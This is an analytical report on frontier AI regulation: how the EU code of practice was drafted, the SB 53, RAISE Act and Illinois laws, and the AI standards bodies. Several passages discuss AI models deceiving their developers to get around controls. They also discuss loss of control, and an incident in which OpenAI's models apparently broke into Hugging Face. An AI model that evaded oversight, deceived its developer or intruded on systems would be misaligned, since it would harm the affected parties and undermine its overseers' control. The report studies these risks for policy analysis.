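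Model developers had better access to the drafters than most other participants. A workshop for them informed the first draft, according to theinternetofthings.eu's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, and more workshops followed. Everyone in the process could submit comments and join working-group discussions. But when the third draft was published, the chairs were still planning additional workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

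Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying in Brussels, argued in April 2025 that this arrangement gave the large developers privileged access and helped them weaken the code. The AI Act lets the AI Office invite developers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society may "support the process". The drafters also needed to know what companies could do in practice. But neither point explains why civil society had to wait so long for its own workshops.

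The third draft drew the strongest protests. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a member of three of the working groups, complained that the draft's requirements "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act" and objected to its weak transparency and its treatment of fundamental rights. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act also wrote to the Commission, objecting that the draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

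The Commission stressed that independent experts had written the code. The drafters said the third draft was meant to streamline the text and add essential detail. In July, those responsible for the safety chapter called it the best framework of its kind in the world, while acknowledging "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. These replies do not address Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint, which was about who had the drafters' attention.

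The drafters' notes are better evidence of influence than the number of workshops or submissions. In them, the drafters link the narrower duty on outside assessment directly to developers' objections. They also explain why they dropped a rule requiring companies to send the AI Office the same safety report they used for their internal decision. Some respondents had warned that, under this rule, legal departments might insist on approving research into risks before it began. That risk is plausible, but without the rule a company can give the regulator a more flattering account than the one it gives its managers.

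No similar explanation links the removal of the numerical targets to company pressure. The companies also did not get everything they wanted, since the code kept outside evaluation and tightened the rules on access after release.

### What the code took from company frameworks

The drafters borrowed most of the safety chapter's structure from the companies. Each signatory writes a safety framework, sets capability thresholds, matches them with safeguards and reports on each model. The first draft described the possible use of "if-then" requirements in much the same terms as Karnofsky had. In the second, the drafters asked companies to learn from other published frameworks and, citing the Seoul pledge, to disclose whether governments have a say in their decisions.

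The code is stricter than most company frameworks about when a company must stop. Under the first draft, a company that had met its own conditions for not proceeding could still have continued if a cost-benefit analysis supported it. The final text removed that option. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The rule covers both development and release, which only half of the company frameworks do.

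The rule contains no exception for a rival's conduct. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and might try to include a comparison with rivals' models, as Google DeepMind's framework does. The company would have to justify those criteria, and the AI Office could reject the justification, which nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can do under their voluntary frameworks.

Some of the code's other requirements also go beyond what companies had promised:

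- Companies must forecast when they expect a model to pass the next risk tier.
- Their regular assessments must record each occasion on which they failed to follow their own framework, and why.
- A model report must justify the decision to proceed and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail.

The final text is less specific on security than the second draft, which named the third of RAND's five levels. A company now defines which attackers it intends to stop, but these must include insiders and non-state outside groups.

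The code also conflicts with OpenAI's April 2025 decision to stop tracking persuasion. Three months later, the code required every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold to its framework in September. The timing suggests the code may have encouraged this change, although the company did not need a legal reason to make it.

### Who signed

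Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three chapters in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest, particularly the copyright provisions. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

The differences affect how these companies demonstrate compliance more than what the law requires of them. xAI must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties, and Meta must do so for all its duties. Meta has not made the code's express promise to proceed only when risks are acceptable, but it must still assess and mitigate them. Its objection that the code goes beyond the Act has some basis, since Article 55 does not mention forecasts or access for outside researchers. But a code that only repeated the Act would have given companies little guidance.

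Signing the code is a poor measure of how cautious a company is. xAI chose to sign the chapter on severe risks, yet a year later the Future of Life Institute still faulted xAI's framework. Mistral signed the whole code but had still not published a full framework. That may not breach the code, which requires companies to give the AI Office an unredacted framework but to publish a summary only "as necessary".

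Anthropic's signature is the hardest to reconcile with later conduct. By signing the code, the company promised to proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable, whatever its rivals do, but in February 2026 it declined to commit unilaterally to the highest safeguards. It can hold both positions because it decides what risk is acceptable, and because companies may write one document for legal compliance and another for their wider policy. Readers who see only the voluntary policy could underestimate what the company must do in Europe.

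### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, companies had these duties but the AI Office could not enforce them. Its powers began on 2 August 2026 for new models and will extend to older ones a year later. The later date matters less because most leading developers have already replaced the models they were selling in mid-2025. The AI Office can demand information, evaluate models itself and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

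Outsiders will find it difficult to judge how well the AI Office uses these powers, because companies send it their frameworks and model reports in confidence. The office could ask difficult questions and obtain better safeguards, or it could accept poor answers, without anyone else knowing.

OpenAI's conduct would be an obvious early test of the code. If an incident or near miss suggests unacceptable risk, a company has reason to reassess its framework immediately, without waiting for the twelve-month review. The break-in at Hugging Face in July looks like such an incident. If the assessment finds that changes are needed, OpenAI must update its framework without undue delay and explain the changes. This duty applies to the framework OpenAI has given the AI Office, which may not be the Preparedness Framework it was still rewriting in the autumn.

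The safety chapter's drafters doubted that the AI Office had enough people for this work. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI. If the computing threshold does cover hundreds of models, even 100 staff would have to choose which to examine closely.

They also recommended reviewing the code regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates only in exceptional cases. A two-year cycle would put the first revision in mid-2027. Under the third draft, an update would have applied only to signatories that signed it, so a company that disliked a stricter version could have declined it and shown its compliance with the Act another way.

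## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The EU requires developers to keep severe risks at an acceptable level, and its regulator can question how they judge that. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but let them decide how much to commit to in it. Legislators in California and New York had first passed stricter bills that barred the release of unreasonably dangerous models. California's governor vetoed one, and New York's governor had the other largely rewritten.

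### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing them. They would also have needed a way to shut the model down completely and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit.

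OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic obtained amendments and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk of xAI supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His criticism of size as a test of danger is fair, but the law he signed a year later uses the same computing threshold and exempts companies with lower revenue from most of its duties.

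Newsom had meanwhile asked a group of experts for advice. Their report emphasised transparency and reporting, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how it led Wiener to rewrite another of his bills, SB 53, in the summer of 2025. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The summer version would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September, shortly before the final vote. Newsom called the result a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

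The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger.

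Suppose a company's tests show that a new model can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, and that its safeguards stop most but not all such requests. Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have argued in court that releasing the model posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, whether the release is legal depends on the company's framework. If the framework requires safeguards that block nearly all such requests, releasing the model breaks the law. If it requires only "appropriate" safeguards, the release is probably lawful as long as the company publishes a summary of its findings.

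SB 53 requires developers only to describe how careful they intend to be and then do that. There is a reasonable case for this approach, because nobody had agreed on what made a risk unreasonable, and under SB 1047 a developer might have learned the answer only when a court ruled against it. But SB 53 creates no duty to take due care, even though the legislature acknowledged in its findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

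SB 53 is stricter than some company frameworks about comparisons with rivals. The risks it covers exclude information that a model gives out if the same information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose AI model). A company therefore can't exclude a danger from the law's definition because a competitor's chatbot already gives the same advice. New York and Illinois copied this wording. However, none of the three laws prohibits a company from including a clause in its framework that makes its commitments depend on what rivals do.

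### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill was already narrower than an early State Senate version, which would have held a developer responsible for harm that another person caused if the developer's activities had made this "substantially easier or more likely". The version that passed held the developer responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was foreseeable, and reasonable precautions could have prevented the harm.

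The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contained the two main duties from SB 1047. It required large developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against unreasonable risk, and barred them from deploying a model that would create such a risk. The bill counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for training and evaluation, so the ban could have applied before any customer had access. Developers also had to record their tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them.

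Governor Kathy Hochul objected to the bill's "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" in a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text before reaching a compromise with its sponsor, Alex Bores. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

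In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which opposed the stronger rules the sponsors wanted. Some of that pressure was aimed at Bores. When he ran for Congress, he became the first target of a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the compromise.

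Hochul had a point about specificity, because the bill did not define "appropriate" or "unreasonable". But instead of defining these terms, the amendments removed both duties that used them. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, which a lack of specificity does not explain. The original bill also let the attorney general seek an injunction, which could have stopped a release. The violations section of the amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, mentions only fines.

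New York kept or added some provisions that California lacks. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework. It must also tell the state who its main owners are and help pay for oversight. If it wants a different schedule for its reports on internal use, the regulator has to agree, whereas in California the developer only has to inform the state. New York's regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The department might use this power to restore some of the detail that the amendments removed.

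### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois passed its law unusually quickly. SB 315 had been an unused business bill since January 2025, and its sponsor filed the spring session's first amendment to it on 11 May 2026. By 27 May both chambers had passed it as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, with sponsors from both parties and votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Daniel Didech, who led the bill in the House, told the Daily Herald that governments had built safeguards for cars, electricity and air travel instead of banning these technologies or leaving them alone. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

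Most of the Illinois text follows the California and New York laws. Its main addition is a yearly audit, which starts in 2028 along with the duty to have a framework. The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. In Illinois, an outside auditor must examine whether it does and assess the company's internal controls.

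The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars an auditor and the company it audits from having a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience with people who understand the safety of the most capable models. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law, though the company may require the auditor to read them on the company's premises and may restrict note-taking. The audit report must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements and the reason for it. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

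These rules are more precise than the auditing provision in the White House Accord, but they leave two gaps. The company chooses its own auditor without needing approval from a public body. The auditor also checks only whether the company complies with its framework and the law's other duties, not whether the framework is good enough. Gallagher made the same objection to voluntary audits. State officials can request the full audit report, but the company may redact their copy too. New York's original bill would have given officials access to a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required.

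Other proposals concern the choice of auditor. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have had the state designate private organisations to certify developers, while AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. Neither bill would have required developers to be audited. DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system, and that two members of Congress, one from each party, have drafted a "Great American AI Act" that would require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors.

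| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, as passed | RAISE, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care | Follow own framework | "Appropriate safeguards" | Follow own framework | Follow own framework |
| Bar on unsafe release | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
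| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then 30 | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |

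The change from training costs to revenue reduces the duties of some new companies. A start-up that spends $300 million on a powerful model but has no sales would have had all the duties in New York's original bill. Under the three enacted laws, it doesn't need a framework. It still has to publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents, but the sections on fines apply only to large developers, so they set no penalty if it fails to report.

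### What counts as an incident

Illinois and New York give companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In all three states, the limit is 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline because it determines whether a company has to report at all.

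All three laws list the same four kinds of incident. Two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

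If a foreign government stole the weights of OpenAI's best model and nobody was hurt, OpenAI would probably not have to report the theft as an incident in any of the three states. New York's original bill would probably have required a report. It counted theft of weights, failure of important controls, and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested as incidents if they provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

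The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would very likely have met New York's original definition of a reportable incident. Because no deaths or injuries were reported, whether it meets the current definition depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and whether the test was designed to elicit that deception. A company could reasonably conclude that it did not have to report one of the year's most serious AI incidents. The laws encourage some voluntary disclosure, and OpenAI published its own account, but incident laws are most useful when a company would rather not disclose.

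### Federal efforts to override state laws

Technology companies and investors have often argued that one federal law would be better than many state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Pozza, Scott and White say the administration is seeking comprehensive federal legislation to replace a patchwork of state laws.

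The objection to a patchwork of state laws has become weaker for the most capable models, because the three states copied so much from each other. Their definitions of catastrophic risk are almost identical, and one framework could probably satisfy all three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also finds that Illinois follows the same structure and that the audit is the most significant difference. The remaining burden is mainly dealing with three regulators and one set of auditors.

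The states have also prepared for federal rules. California and New York may let companies report incidents under an equivalent or stricter federal rule instead. In Illinois, companies can comply with a designated federal rule instead of the whole state law, but only if that rule also requires equivalent audits. A weak federal law would not qualify, although Congress could still override the state law directly. Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, was looser. It would have treated a developer with a written safety protocol as compliant with some duties if the developer agreed to follow the EU's code of practice or reached a certain kind of agreement with a federal agency.

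SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a Pentagon contract required a developer to provide a model without a safeguard it had promised in its framework, the contract could override the state's requirement that the developer follow that framework.

### The incentive to promise less

Suppose one developer promises that an outside laboratory will test its safeguards before every release, then has nine models tested and skips the tenth. Another promises only to consider outside testing where useful, and never has a model tested. Under all three states' laws, only the first developer has clearly broken its framework and could be fined, so its lawyers would have good reason to suggest the second developer's wording.

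The fine alone is unlikely to have much effect on what companies promise. The maximum of $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer just over the $500 million threshold, and far less for the largest developers. A company that could earn more by breaking its framework might do so and pay the fine. The low maximum also gives companies less reason to weaken their frameworks. A public lawsuit by an attorney general could cost a company more than the fine, particularly if it is listed on a stock exchange.

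SB 53 also makes weakened commitments easier to spot by requiring companies to publish and justify material changes within 30 days, a rule New York and Illinois have copied. A company that makes such a change by quietly replacing the file, as Zhu found some had done, now risks a fine.

The law weakens this duty by setting no standard for a good justification. "Competitors do not do this" would probably be enough, and the state can't reject a change because the reasons for it are poor. The company also has 30 days after a change to publish it, so it could weaken a safeguard and release a model days later, before anyone outside had seen the new text. The attorney general might argue that the old version still applied until the company published its replacement. A company whose first framework was vague may never need to justify a change, because it has few specific commitments to weaken.

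The duty doesn't apply either when a company reinterprets a commitment without changing its text. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, whose release critics said also breached SB 53, the attorney general can sue, and a judge could decide what the company promised. In Illinois, an auditor might find the problem earlier.

### Separate documents for regulators

A company can also limit what the state enforces by writing one document for the law and keeping its more ambitious promises in another. Anthropic and OpenAI both have separate documents. Google DeepMind does not seem to, so SB 53 probably applies directly to its voluntary framework.

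Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company policies provided a foundation for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and that Anthropic has since published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations. Anthropic announced the framework in December 2025 and said it covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. Two months later, version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations, which left the voluntary policy narrower on these subjects than the legally required framework.

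The separation also affects which changes Anthropic must explain. If the compliance document is its framework under SB 53, Anthropic must justify material changes to that document but not to the Responsible Scaling Policy. It would then have had no legal duty to give reasons when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Anthropic explained the decision at length anyway, but another company might not.

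OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. The document serves as OpenAI's framework under California's law and as the public summary of the framework it needs under the EU's code. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applied the relevant parts to particular legal duties.

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
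|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Release | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | No release while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
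| Development | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | May continue if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Rivals' conduct | Can justify weaker safeguards | No provision |
| Changes | Safety Advisory Group recommends them | Legal staff oversee them; published justification within 30 days |

The legal document covers more subjects and much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, and it has no clause on rivals. But its upper two tiers for weapons and cyberattacks closely match the Framework's High and Critical levels, so a model would reach them at about the same point. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, as with GPT-5.3-Codex.

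OpenAI's voluntary document is more specific than its legal document about what the company must do. It requires OpenAI to guard against misaligned models in internal use and to halt development at the Critical level. The legal document does not include these duties in the same form, and it covers internal use only "in some cases". In it, OpenAI writes that it "may" ask outside experts to help assess risks. SB 53 allows this because it only requires a company to describe its approach to outside assessment.

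OpenAI's lawyers also have more control over changes to the legal document. They oversee the process and decide which updates are necessary. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of OpenAI's Irish company see material changes "for oversight", but the text does not explicitly give either body a veto. This is a sensible way to keep a compliance document up to date with the law, but it gives the safety staff less influence than they have over the Preparedness Framework.

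The clearest difference between the EU's code and California's law is harmful manipulation, which the code requires companies to assess and California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, but a year later it listed influence operations and election interference among the risks in its legal document. The EU's code is probably why OpenAI added them.

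OpenAI has brought manipulation back as a risk but sets no tiers for it, while each of the other risks has three. It calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. It made much the same argument earlier, when it dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. The EU's code requires measurable tiers for manipulation, so the public document alone does not seem to meet the code. The confidential version that OpenAI must give the AI Office may contain these tiers.

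The Preparedness Framework is still partly subject to SB 53, even though OpenAI wrote a separate document. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general could therefore seek a fine if OpenAI claimed to be following the Preparedness Framework while knowingly ignoring it, but probably not if OpenAI openly abandoned a promise that appears only there.

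## Technical standards at ISO, CEN-CENELEC and NIST

California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework how it takes account of national and international standards. The EU relies on standards much more heavily. Its AI Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves most of the detail to standards written by committees of experts. By October 2026, more than three years after the European Commission requested these standards, companies could rely on only one. The EU had meanwhile postponed the duties the standards were supposed to explain.

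### How a standard is made

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, write global AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up their own Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. A European standard normally goes through five steps:

1. The Commission requests a standard, or a national standards body proposes one.
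2. A working group of experts drafts it.
3. In an enquiry, national bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR collect comments from anyone interested and vote on the draft.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.
5. CEN or CENELEC ratifies and publishes it.

The European Commission must also check a harmonised standard against the law before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. That citation creates the presumption of compliance. By contrast, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, consulted the public on drafts of its AI framework and settled the final text itself, without national votes.

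Experts at ISO and CEN-CENELEC work by consensus, which means that no important group still objects to a substantial point. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, but a large company or national delegation that keeps objecting can hold up a draft. Often the easiest way to satisfy the objector is to change "shall", which marks a requirement, to "should", which marks only a recommendation.

Suppose a draft says a developer "shall" have an independent laboratory test its safeguards, and several delegations object to the cost. If the group changes "shall" to "should", everyone can support the text, and a company that never hires a laboratory can still claim to follow the standard.

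An anonymous expert who worked on both SC 42 and JTC 21 said in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that requirements cost companies money and that lobbying had often kept ISO and IEC texts limited to recommendations. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said openly that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. This is a particular problem for the AI Act, because only requirements can support a presumption of compliance.

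### Three texts on acceptable risk

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard, in December 2023. It requires an organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assess its AI systems against them and deal with the risks it finds. It sets no maximum level of risk.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance that sorts risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST expressly declined to prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, because that depends on the setting and the use. It advised organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system when the risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, but it left each organisation to decide whether its own system had reached that point.

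The European text is EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft). According to the abstract in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it sets requirements for the quality-management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, mainly high-risk ones. Article 9 of the AI Act itself requires that the remaining risk to health, safety and fundamental rights be "acceptable", but doesn't define the word. A separate European standard on risk management, still a draft, is meant to help companies apply it.

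| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | EN 18286 with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | The organisation's AI risks and objectives | Harm to people, organisations and the environment | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Who first decides what is acceptable | The organisation | The organisation | The provider, whose decision a regulator can challenge |
| Effect of following it | A certificate, if the organisation wants one | None in law | Presumed compliance with the AI Act's rules on quality management |

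None of the three gives a number. The main difference is whether anyone outside the company can reject its answer.

### Why a certificate doesn't show that a product is safe

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. An auditor awards this certificate after examining an organisation's records and policies and checking that staff follow the policies. The auditor does not have to attack the company's models or measure how much they would help someone build a weapon.

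A company could get the certificate while another with a safer product is refused it. For example, the first company might decide to accept safeguards that fail against 20 per cent of attempts to get around them, measure a failure rate of 18 per cent, record the result and have a manager approve it. The second company's safeguards might fail only 1 per cent of the time, but it might keep poor records and skip its internal reviews.

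Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company's system may still do harm even if the company completes every step a standard requires. There is still a reasonable case for procedural standards. They apply to many products and don't go out of date with each new model, and a company without a procedure for finding problems will probably miss some. But a customer would be wrong to read the certificate as a safety rating.

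### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality-management system. US participants and large technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to meet this requirement, according to the expert who worked on both committees. A Microsoft employee had edited the ISO standard and was also the editor for this subject at JTC 21. Global companies would have saved money by following one standard everywhere.

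The Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable because it has a different aim and a different idea of risk. In ISO's standard, risk means risk to the organisation, whereas in the AI Act it means risk to people. If recruitment software wrongly rejects disabled applicants, a company using ISO's definition could weigh the chance of a lawsuit against the cost of fixing the software. Under the AI Act, it has to consider the harm to the applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess effects on individuals and society, but it gives them much more freedom than the Act does in deciding how to respond.

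JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what suited the AI Act and departing from the rest. Here consensus prevented a weaker text from passing unchanged, but it delayed the standard by more than a year. The resulting standard, EN 18286, also covers management systems, so following it doesn't prove that a product is safe either. A company that follows it still has to show separately that it meets the Act's rules on risk, data and cybersecurity.

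### JTC 21's missed deadlines

In May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, the Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, by April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 explains only part of the delay. In February 2025 about a dozen EU officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Later that year, Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which leads JTC 21's work on widening participation.

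To save time, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to hand the most delayed drafts to small groups of selected experts and to let standards skip the formal vote if the enquiry was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that, when a draft skips the vote, JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If a national body approves such a draft but asks for a stricter requirement, the first edition will therefore not include that requirement.

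Leaders of several of the standards projects asked the board to restore the consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports a similar warning from committee members. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was "exceptional and temporary" and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. The change could make standards stricter or looser, because a small group can keep a demanding requirement that a single delegation would have blocked, but can also drop one more easily. The outcome therefore depends more on which experts are chosen.

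EN 18286, the standard on quality management systems, went to enquiry on 30 October 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system* (2026). It became the first harmonised standard for the AI Act when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal in October, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The drafts on risk management and logging (automatically recording what a system does) had gone to enquiry in May.

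| Subject | Text | Progress by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published and cited by the Commission |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry began in May; not yet published |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry began in May; not yet published |
| How the standards fit together | prCEN/CLC/TR 18347 | In development |
| Other requested subjects, such as cybersecurity | Several drafts | In development |

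According to a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 in development. The 18 include reports and texts that give no presumption of compliance, so the figure overstates how far the work has progressed. One of the 18 sets out the competence that professional AI ethicists need.

### Two accounts of the postponement

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. As Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes, it did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, which include the most capable ones.

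The official explanation for the delay is that the standards were late. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said the delay would ensure that standards and guidelines were ready first and was "not about backing down from the rules". Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) also describes the reason as practical rather than political, because several member states had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, 2025) estimated that companies would have about six months to apply the standards after publication, when they needed at least twelve, though Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of a German industry association.

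The other account is that companies and the US government wanted weaker rules, and the missing standards gave the EU a reason to delay them. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* cites reports that American and European technology firms had lobbied to ease the rules and that Washington had raised concerns. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suggested that large companies might also have slowed JTC 21 on purpose to keep the work at ISO. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 did cause a delay that suited these companies, but the delay is weak evidence that they intended it, because a company that sincerely preferred one global standard would have argued for it in the same way.

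The standards were late, but this did not force the EU to postpone the duties. Companies can show compliance without a harmonised standard, and the AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was not planning to do so at that stage.

The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved AI in machinery largely out of the Act and into the rules for machinery. Germany and other member states, backed by industrial federations, had wanted the same treatment for many more products. Late standards probably explain why legislators agreed so easily to the postponement, but they do not explain why legislators loosened these other rules at the same time, which pressure from industry explains better.

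The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if JTC 21 is late again, unless the EU passes another amendment. There is now less reason to slow the committee's work to gain time.

### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and identified 143 people:

| Whom they represent | People | Share |
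|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38 per cent |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17 per cent |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16 per cent |
| Civil society | 13 | 9 per cent |
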